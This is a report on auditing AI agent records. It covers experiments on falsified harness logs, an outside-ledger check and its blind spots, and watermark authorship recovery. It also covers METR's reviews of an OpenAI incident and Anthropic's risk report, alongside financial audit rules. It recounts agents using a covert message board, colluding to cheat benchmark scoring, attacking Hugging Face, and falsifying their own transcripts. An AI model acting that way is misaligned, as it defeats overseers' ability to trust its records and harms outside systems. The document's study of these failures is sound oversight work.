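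| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Difference in points | Logs with a removed entry flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 43.5 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 43.5 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 28.7 | 22% |
| Human majority | 36.5% | 9.6% | 26.9 | 35% |

A reader who guessed would flag altered and clean logs equally often, so the difference between the two rates matters more than the rate for altered logs alone. Gemini flagged the largest share of altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean ones, and its difference is the same as Sonnet's. DeepSeek did hardly better than guessing on logs with a removed entry, the kind of alteration that matters most for completeness. It flagged 22 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the clean logs.

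*Hearsay* also gave Sonnet and DeepSeek the 28 false logs from the seal test, along with honest logs from the same harness, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet rejected 5 of 13 honest logs, 7 of 14 with a missing reply, and all 14 with a statement added by the harness. DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 honest logs, 8 of 14 with a missing reply, and 11 of 14 with an added statement, so its answers didn't separate logs with added statements from honest ones. *Hearsay* concludes that neither model can tell an omission from an honest log. The samples are small and come from one harness, and in the larger test Sonnet did show some ability to notice removed entries, though it missed about three in five.

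*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same asymmetry in earlier language models, which did poorly at the simple task of identifying passages removed from documents. They did considerably better when placeholders marked the removed text, which suggests that a log should mark its known gaps. But placeholders can also look suspicious. In *Hearsay*, those that replaced repeated text raised Gemini's false alarm rate by about ten points.

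*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a model judge that passed an AI-written clinical note from which the researchers had deleted a critical examination finding. A check that went through the facts one by one detected the deletion, but missed it in a version where a later passage still mentioned the finding.

Agents have also falsified logs outside experiments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

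### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log, so Dai and colleagues put a recorder at each of those points. A proxy between the harness and the model keeps every request and reply, and a second recorder notes every process that starts and every file that changes. These entries form an append-only, hash-chained ledger that the harness doesn't write, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

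A script splits the log and the ledger into units, such as one piece of agent text or one tool output, and compares them in both directions. If R is the set of units in the log and L the set in the ledger, then

L \ R = units that the log left out

R \ L = units in the log that the ledger doesn't support

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. A changed entry can show up in both sets. The second comparison needs a short list of exemptions for each log format, because a harness may legitimately write some text of its own, such as an error message.

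The team used a script because the ledger hadn't helped the model readers much. In the first set of runs, the ledger changed how often they named the bug by no more than about two points. But the team never asked the readers to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a model might still be useful for that.

The GPT-5.5 runs are the best test because the team fixed all its rules and exemptions before the first run. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for unsupported entries flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but correctly, because those logs lacked the refused calls. To check that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything, the team also compared 199 clean logs from this and the previous set with the ledger of a different run, and the script flagged all of them.

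On altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, which covered all five formats, the comparison reported 109 of 115 alterations, including 43 of 44 removed entries. The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because the team added exemptions after reading the logs. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the script flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, mostly because of one harmless pattern. With the added exemptions, it flagged one.

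The clean result on the GPT-5.5 runs covers only three harnesses, but the team later tested the other two under the same frozen rules. For those two, the search for unsupported entries flagged none of the 56 clean logs, and the comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations. Five of those 52 count only because the team corrected how its script read one database format.

Finally, the team gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one false entry past the script in each of 100 logs. The original check caught 65. The other 35 all used the same gap, which the team closed with a one-line repair after the first 50 attempts. The repaired check caught all of the second 50, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness that the original had passed.

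### What the ledger can miss

The proxy captures only what passes between the harness and the model. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so if the harness misreports it, the ledger has no copy of the true text. The comparison missed two alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs, one of them for this reason. The process recorder keeps the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed, but not what the program printed.

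In a separate test, a modified harness reported to the model and recorded in the log that a failed software test had passed. The proxy stored the same false result, because that was what the model had received. The exit codes, however, revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred and produced no false positives in 14 runs without it. They would not have helped if the command had succeeded and only its output had been false.

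The script doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, since nobody else witnesses them, and it ignores passages shorter than 20 characters. In the DeepSeek runs, 62 of 2,144 model calls contained nothing the script could match, sometimes because the agent had issued only a short command.

The design also assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the GPT-5.5 runs by isolating the harness so that the proxy was its only way out. In the original setup, the harness had credentials that would have let it insert ledger entries, although none of the five did so.

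The operator is a harder problem, because whoever runs the database can rewrite the ledger. A ledger on the operator's own servers therefore isn't an independent record, and an auditor would need a copy that the operator can't change. OpenAI, which supplied GPT-5.5, had stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses that the team tested later, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An organisation that hosts its own model would have no such outside copy.

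All the tasks involved code on a single machine and lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that issues refunds acts on someone else's system, and this kind of ledger would show that the agent called the payment tool, but not whether the money moved or whether a manager approved the refund.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes the log is missing entirely, for example when someone has pasted text from several agents into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tried to recover which agent wrote which part. *Auditable Agents*, which shares some authors with that paper, cites the results as evidence that accountability can partly survive the loss of logs.

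The method has to be in place before the agents run. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to each candidate. Every agent gets a secret key that shifts these probabilities slightly in its own pattern. An auditor who holds the keys can later measure how well token j fits the pattern of agent a, written xⱼ(a), and average this over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

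f(t, a) = (1/w) · (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a))

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. A marked shift in its lead over the runner-up suggests that another agent took over.

Nian and colleagues tested this on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star (around a central agent) or a branching tree. The method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent, with little difference between the three layouts. Two older language models given only the text scored 19 to 32 per cent, not far above guessing. Existing watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text, came much closer. The better of the two tested scored 79 to 84 per cent, depending on the setting.

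So an auditor can learn which agent probably wrote each passage and in what order the passages appear in the final text. The method doesn't show which agents communicated with each other, and it can't recover a tool call or an approval that left no trace in the text. *Auditable Agents* says that the method doesn't support checking compliance with a policy or repairing an altered record. In the refund example, the method might identify the agent that wrote "the manager approved this", but it wouldn't help establish whether the manager had approved the refund.

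The signal is also much less accurate at assigning blame. In a test on transcripts of failed tasks with the agents' names removed, a model using the recovered authorship identified the agent responsible in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases. Without it, the model was right in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, and with the names intact it was right in 33 to 54 per cent. The model was small and old, so a current one might do better. The signal weakens when someone rewrites the text heavily, and Nian and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it.

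### Marking a log complete because it reads well

Suppose one log in ten has an alteration like those in the experiment. Going by the rates in the table above, if Sonnet reads a log and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the log is altered falls from 10 per cent to about 6. If the human panel finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 7. If all the alterations are removed entries and DeepSeek finds nothing wrong, the chance stays at almost 10. When a reader finds nothing wrong with a log, an auditor therefore has some reassurance that nobody has tampered with it, but very little that nothing is missing.

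As in the email case, treating a log as complete when it isn't can lead to errors in either direction. An auditor can miss a violation because the log of actions has a gap, or mistake a proper refund for a violation because the approval is missing from the log of approvals.

An auditor who has only the harness's log should therefore report that the log's completeness is not established, however orderly it looks, and return PARTIAL or UNDECIDABLE for any claim that depends on the log being complete. Comparing the log with an outside ledger can justify a stronger statement, but only about the kinds of event the ledger records. The auditor should name those kinds of event in the report and state who could have altered the ledger.

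## METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic with limited access

In *Hearsay*, the researchers ran the agents themselves and kept their own second record. Investigators of a real incident get only the records the company kept and agrees to share. The nonprofit METR worked under these conditions at two AI companies in 2026. In the summer it studied an attack by OpenAI's agents, and in October it published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its own models.

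Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and roughly a third of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server and worked together to look for ways to cheat the automated scoring. On 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, which shut them out two days later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

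### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the OpenAI review with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who joined them on contract. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

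OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded other matters, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked.

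OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. It removed some figures and background on how it had trained and used the main model. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can't check this, but the investigators saw the full text and had no part in the incident.

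OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators say they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their substantive claims.

### The records and who selected them

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they worked from two sets of data that OpenAI's staff extracted. One was a copy of the main message board. It had 1.2 million entries, but many were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other set held about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

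On the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show what the attacking agents did, but not what share of the agents attacked, because the selection left out agents that stayed away. For the third visit OpenAI chose 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, by a more neutral rule. It took the ExploitGym runs of the two main models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, for example, they thought a name that recurred in the messages referred to a project phase, but it usually referred to an agent that was organising much of the work.

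To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. This resembles the comparison with an outside ledger in *Hearsay*, except that OpenAI held both records. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, but most transcripts lacked short stretches, so the data covered only a little over 90 per cent of what those agents did there. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If the investigators had traced exactly 90 messages, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 83 to 95 per cent.

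The test could reveal gaps in the transcripts but not in the board, because messages sent elsewhere never entered the sample. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through that server. The investigators found the estimate consistent with what they saw, but didn't examine it carefully. They also found agents exchanging files through outside services, apparently on a small scale.

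OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by the 19th agents had obtained permissions that probably let them edit or delete its messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents did so, since the agents had little reason to and every attempt in the transcripts seems to have failed. But the investigators had no transcripts from the 19th, so they couldn't rule it out. Agents had also partly falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they couldn't exclude subtler ones.

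The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A field missing from every entry can therefore sometimes be estimated, but the order of events in the report depends partly on those estimates.

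Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion, which was the closest thing to an independent record. The investigators used this timeline and OpenAI's account for technical details of the attack. The timeline also confirmed one date in the transcripts, 13 July, when Hugging Face reported cutting off access.

### Relying on a model to read the transcripts

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for a person to inspect. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The rest had run on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, so the investigators couldn't question it or run experiments on it.

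The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One missed a large amount of data in a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have been too harsh.

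The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in six days without AI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, calls this a paradox of investigating powerful AI. Relying on AI also adds uncertainty that a count of missing records leaves out, because an auditor can have a transcript but see only an unreliable summary of it.

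### Firm findings, hedged findings and open questions

Wijk and colleagues were much surer of some answers than of others.

| Finding or question | How far the investigators committed themselves | Basis or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agents collaborated on a large scale and hundreds joined the attack | Firm, with rounded numbers | Messages matched to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them |
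| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Firm | The agents' written reasoning |
| The main motive was to learn how the scoring worked | Hedged ("seemed") | Passages that AI readers had largely selected |
| Only two models took part | Hedged (the vast majority or all of the agents) | Some relevant runs may be missing |
| Agents didn't alter the board before OpenAI copied it | Hedged (unlikely to have been altered) | No transcripts from 19 July |
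| Why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July | Not established | The investigators suspect an outside process but found no record of one |
| Whether those agents would have managed to cheat | Not established | Their runs ended too early |

Both firm findings are about things that happened, whereas two of the hedged findings are claims that something did not happen or that nobody else was involved. This pattern fits the proofs by Zhao and colleagues.

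The table leaves out the weakest part of the record, the ten days before 6 July. On that date, after a security investigation, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the server, and according to OpenAI this erased every earlier message. The investigators saw only one transcript from those ten days. OpenAI attested that they weren't missing any critical steps. So for more than half of the 18 days in scope, the finding that nothing important is missing depends on OpenAI's attestation.

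A company can give such an assurance honestly and still be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic staff discovered the omission in August because they were assembling records that METR had asked for. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

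### Did OpenAI's terms prevent an independent inquiry?

One can object that the inquiry was independent only in name, because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, extracted the data and could redact the result. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's plan to host METR staff permanently. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and is too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. This objection also applies to OpenAI, which could have refused the second and third visits.

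In practice, OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked for it, and the investigators published unflattering findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed that OpenAI's own report on the incident had left the most important questions mostly unanswered. He found the outside report far more revealing and more alarming. The terms evidently allowed damaging conclusions about the events in scope.

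They also determined which events those were. OpenAI's reason for stopping at 13 July makes sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. In an account Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that five agents had built on other agents' work that day to run commands on its research computers, and that they had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

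Wijk and colleagues found that no agent discovered a general way around the scoring during the period they reviewed. That finding still stands, but anyone who extended it to the following week would have underestimated how far the agents got. The investigators stated on the second page that the later events were out of scope, much as a financial auditor must disclose any limits management places on the work.

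A question that the review's terms excluded also differs from one that the records can't answer. Nobody can recover the erased messages from before 6 July unless another copy exists. The agreed scope excluded the events of 14 to 19 July, but a second inquiry with access to OpenAI's logs might settle much of what happened then. If a PARTIAL verdict lists both gaps only as "open", readers can't tell that one of them could be closed on request.

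### Two verdicts on Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review concerned a broader claim and used much less evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the danger that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) causes a catastrophe. The section bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

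For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore judged the company's description of its evidence, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had at least seen transcripts. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

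METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training.

A reviewer judges whether the risk is low from everything they know, including things that aren't in the report. But whether the report's evidence is sufficient depends on how different that evidence would look if the risk were high.

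Invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90 per cent sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 9 to 1, because the models don't seem capable of much harm. The company then presents clean test results. Suppose such tests come out clean 95 per cent of the time if the risk is low, and 80 per cent of the time if it is high. The odds become

9 × 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 10.7

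or a probability of about 91 per cent. The reviewer agrees with the company, but the tests have added barely one percentage point. A reader who started at 50 per cent would reach only 54. If a high-risk model passed the tests just 5 per cent of the time, the same reader would reach 95 per cent, and the tests would deserve most of the credit.

Agreement based on a model's limited capabilities gives less support to a more capable successor, and tests that can't detect a high risk stay inadequate until somebody improves them. A company that quotes only METR's agreement in support of a stronger model would be using the verdict for something it doesn't cover.

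The burden of proof also determines which of the two verdicts decides the outcome. If Anthropic must show that its models are safe, the review counts against it because the evidence was inadequate, but if a critic must show that they are dangerous, Anthropic prevails because the reviewers thought the risk was probably low. Zhao and colleagues' proposed rule would return UNDECIDABLE here, which is accurate but omits the reviewers' estimate of the risk. An auditor can report both that estimate and the finding that the evidence was inadequate, provided that readers can tell them apart.

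### When the auditor sees more than the reader

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. After reading them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who assumed the withheld part resembled the published part would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding bad news. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and this might well include examples of weak monitoring. But withholding material for an innocent reason can still leave a misleading selection if the material most dangerous to publish is also the least favourable to the company.

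Anthropic announced in the same update that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The October reviewers hadn't had this access, but another METR team used extensive non-public data for two documents published on 5 November. Both documents concern the danger of automated research and development, which is that AI could speed up research enough to contribute to a catastrophe.

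METR's verdict was no simpler when it had more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A single grade covering both questions would have obscured that warning. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, METR said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

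The November documents were in one respect harder for readers outside the company to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the team share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

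Greater access had thus filled gaps in the evidence for METR but not for its readers. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the evidence they can't see, so Gyges's doubts about METR's independence matter most here. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they are taking on trust.

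## Financial audit: qualified opinions and missing documents

METR had to explain its verdicts in its own words because reviewers of AI companies have no standard terms for missing evidence. By contrast, when financial auditors can't check part of a company's accounts, their rules determine which opinion to give, how to word it and what to do if the company caused the problem.

The international rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, publishes. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's equivalent, *AS 3105* (2017), which mostly agrees with ISA 705.

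### Four opinions

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material error gives a clean opinion. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. The amount of money is one factor, but the PCAOB also asks auditors to consider how much the item matters to the business, as inventory does to a manufacturer.

An effect is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts. An effect on a single item is also pervasive if that item could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, and so is one on disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. The opinion then depends on two questions:

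| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

When evidence is missing, the auditor considers how wrong the accounts could be, rather than how wrong they probably are. In one sample report in ISA 705, the auditor can't access the books of a foreign business in which the company holds a stake, and qualifies the opinion. In another, the auditor meets the same obstacle at a joint venture that makes up over 90 per cent of the group's net assets, and disclaims, which means giving no opinion.

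An adverse opinion requires enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong, so an auditor can't give one just because documents are missing. A company also can't get a clean opinion by pointing out that nobody has found an error. The PCAOB prohibits auditors from using a disclaimer to avoid reporting material errors they believe the accounts contain.

Materiality makes this scheme less strict than the rule in the email case, which required a match for every email. A financial auditor who couldn't find one ordinary invoice out of 10,000 would normally give a clean opinion, because a single invoice rarely matters to the accounts as a whole.

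Auditors use "qualified" both for errors they found and for evidence they couldn't get, so readers have to check the wording to tell which is meant. An auditor who found an error writes "except for the effects of" the matter, and one who lacked evidence writes "except for the possible effects of" it. Both standards rule out "subject to" as too weak. PCAOB also forbids auditors to make the exception about the restriction on their work instead of its possible effects on the accounts. By that rule, an auditor of the 100 refunds shouldn't write "except for 10 missing log entries". The exception should be for any of those 10 refunds that no manager approved, since the customer needs to know about those.

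After disclaiming an opinion, an auditor cannot give clean opinions on individual items in the same report, because readers might give them more weight than the disclaimer. The auditor must still describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion. In the refund example, the ban on clean opinions would keep the auditor from saying anything in favour of the 90 approvals, which a customer might reasonably want to hear about, but it would also prevent the customer from treating those 90 as representative of the other 10.

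### When management limits the audit

An auditor should find some problems before starting work. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, requires a practitioner to check before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria to judge against and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adapts these preconditions, using the policy as the criteria and the records as the evidence. If a company keeps no record of approvals, an auditor has reason to decline the job rather than accept it and return PARTIAL. METR also agreed to OpenAI's cut-off date at this stage, before the work started.

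Management may also impose a limit later, for example by stopping the auditor from watching a stock count or from asking customers to confirm what they owe. If the limit is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, ISA 705 prescribes these steps:

1. The auditor asks management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, the auditor informs the people who oversee it, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
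3. If that fails and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion.
4. If the possible effects are also pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaims. Before withdrawing, the auditor tells the board about any errors already found that would have affected the opinion.

IAASA, Ireland's audit regulator, kept the same steps in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), which applies to financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

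Under ISA 705, management's refusal to provide evidence doesn't prove that it is hiding something, though it may change how the auditor views the risk of fraud and whether to keep the client. But the PCAOB expects auditors ordinarily to disclaim an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. In the United States, the same missing evidence could therefore lead to a disclaimer if management withheld it but only to a qualified opinion if a fire destroyed it.

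Routine deletion doesn't excuse missing evidence either. Under PCAOB guidance on uncertain items, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, auditors have reason to qualify or disclaim their opinion when evidence once existed but they can't get it, even if it is missing because of the company's record retention policy. By the same logic, a company that deletes its agent's logs after 30 days would get no credit for following its own policy.

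### Counting an untestable item as a failure

Auditors usually test a sample of transactions, and some of the documents they ask for turn out to be lost. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on sampling, contains the rule for such items.

Auditors test controls by checking whether staff followed a procedure, such as approving each payment, and call each failure a deviation. They test details by checking the amounts themselves, and call each error a misstatement. If an auditor can't apply the planned check or a suitable alternative to a selected item, the item counts as a deviation or a misstatement, depending on the test.

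The auditor first tries an alternative check. If a customer doesn't reply to a letter asking about a debt, for example, the auditor can look for a later payment that settled it. The auditor may replace an item only if the check doesn't apply to it, as with a cheque that the company properly cancelled, and not because a document is lost.

Suppose an auditor picks 50 of a company's 1,000 refunds at random. The records show a manager's approval for 47 and establish that 1 had none. The entries for the other 2 are gone, and the manager doesn't remember them. Then

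estimated deviation rate = (deviations found + untestable items) / items selected = (1 + 2) / 50 = 6 per cent

If the auditor had dropped the 2 untestable refunds, the rate would have been 1/48, or about 2 per cent. An auditor who had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 5 per cent would have relied on the approval procedure at 2 per cent, but can't at 6 per cent. When testing a control, the auditor also uses the sample rate as the estimate for the whole population, so 6 per cent here means about 60 refunds, before any allowance for sampling error.

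The auditor uses that estimate to decide whether to rely on the approval procedure, and a lost entry gives no reason to do so. The estimate isn't a finding that 60 refunds lacked approval or that anyone hid the two missing entries. The FRC standard treats overrating a control as a worse mistake than underrating it, because overrating is more likely to lead to the wrong opinion. Underrating usually just creates more work, such as enlarging the sample, testing a different control or asking management to investigate. If auditors replaced lost items with ones they could check, they would also reward companies for losing awkward documents.

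The auditor considers blame in a separate step, when investigating the nature and cause of each deviation. If several deviations come from the same period or location, the auditor may decide to check every item from that period or location. The standard mentions only at this step that deviations may be intentional and indicate fraud. The auditor may also treat a deviation as an anomaly, but only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it isn't representative of the other items. A company that blames a server crash for the two lost entries would therefore have to help the auditor show that the crash didn't affect the other refunds.

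Han's rule that losing a record must never reverse a verdict still holds here if the auditor keeps the estimate separate from the verdict on each refund. The auditor counts the 2 refunds as deviations in the estimate but still judges each one undecidable.

The default also works only for items the auditor knows about. Under ISA 530, the auditor must obtain evidence that the population is complete before sampling from it. For the refunds, that means sampling from the payment provider's list rather than the agent's own log.

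### The Pentagon's missing transactions

The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has never been able to give its auditors such a list. Its Office of Inspector General (DoW OIG) disclaimed an opinion on the department's accounts every year from 2018 to 2025. In November 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report of a ninth failure (*Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*).

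DoW OIG describes the 2025 audit in *DoW Financial Statement Audit*. The department receives nearly a trillion dollars a year and tracks the money through more than 426 financial systems, but it couldn't produce a complete and accurate list of them. It also couldn't produce all the transactions behind the figures in its accounts, so nobody could verify that those figures were complete. The auditors reported 26 material weaknesses, all of which they had reported before, and sent management 2,485 notices of problems.

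The gaps were pervasive in both senses. They affected stock, buildings, debts and costs, and some were in the largest parts of the department. Several smaller parts received clean opinions in their own audits, but a few large ones received disclaimers, which contributed to the disclaimer for the whole department.

Along with the disclaimer, DoW OIG reported some errors it had established. The department had left the assets of the F-35 fighter programme out of its accounts because it couldn't get reliable data on them, and DoW OIG concluded that the accounts were "materially misstated and incomplete" as a result. The department had also reported $18.9 billion of unspent money as spent. An auditor who returned PARTIAL for the March emails would likewise have to list tx-23.

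Deccan Herald's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for the sixth straight year* explains that a disclaimer reflects a shortage of reliable data and not necessarily any misuse of funds. The missing data doesn't show that the department spent the money properly either. News reports usually just call these results failures, which invites readers to assume that the money was stolen or wasted.

The department's chief financial officer gave a more favourable account of the 2026 results. According to The Straits Times, 14 of the department's 25 separately audited parts passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and those 14 held 56 per cent of its assets and 86 per cent of its liabilities. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) reports that the department's own figures, over 56 per cent of assets and over 90 per cent of liabilities, include opinions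 it didn't expect until January and February 2027. The clean share may therefore have been smaller in November than reported in the headlines.

After the 2025 disclaimer, the department began to concentrate on producing evidence for its material balances instead of relying on its internal controls, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. More than 300 government auditors have been checking stock in warehouses around the world. For the 2026 audit, officials also took data samples from 61 core systems on a newer data platform, to avoid relying on the oldest software. This should help with transactions that reached the platform, but sampling it can't uncover transactions that are missing from it.

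The disclaimers have had few consequences for the department so far. The law requires a clean opinion by the end of 2028, but meanwhile the administration is asking Congress for a record $1.5 trillion in defence spending.

### One lost hour or one lost field

Suppose a company says that its agent paid only approved suppliers in March. The bank confirms that the agent paid out £2 million and gives a total for each hour, but not the names of the recipients, which are only in the agent's log. If the log has no entries for one hour, the auditor can use the bank's total for that hour to judge how much the gap matters:

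| Gap in the agent's log | Money affected | Likely opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet hour | £4,000 (0.2 per cent) | Clean, since the gap isn't material |
| One busy hour | £300,000 (15 per cent) | Qualified, except for possible payments to unapproved suppliers in that hour |
| The hour of the monthly payment run | £1.9 million (95 per cent) | Disclaimer |
| The recipient, in every entry | £2 million (100 per cent) | Disclaimer |

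The length of a gap is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An hour is little more than a thousandth of March, but it can contain nearly all the money, just as a single joint venture made up over 90 per cent of a group's assets. The thresholds in the table are judgments, and another auditor might disclaim at 15 per cent.

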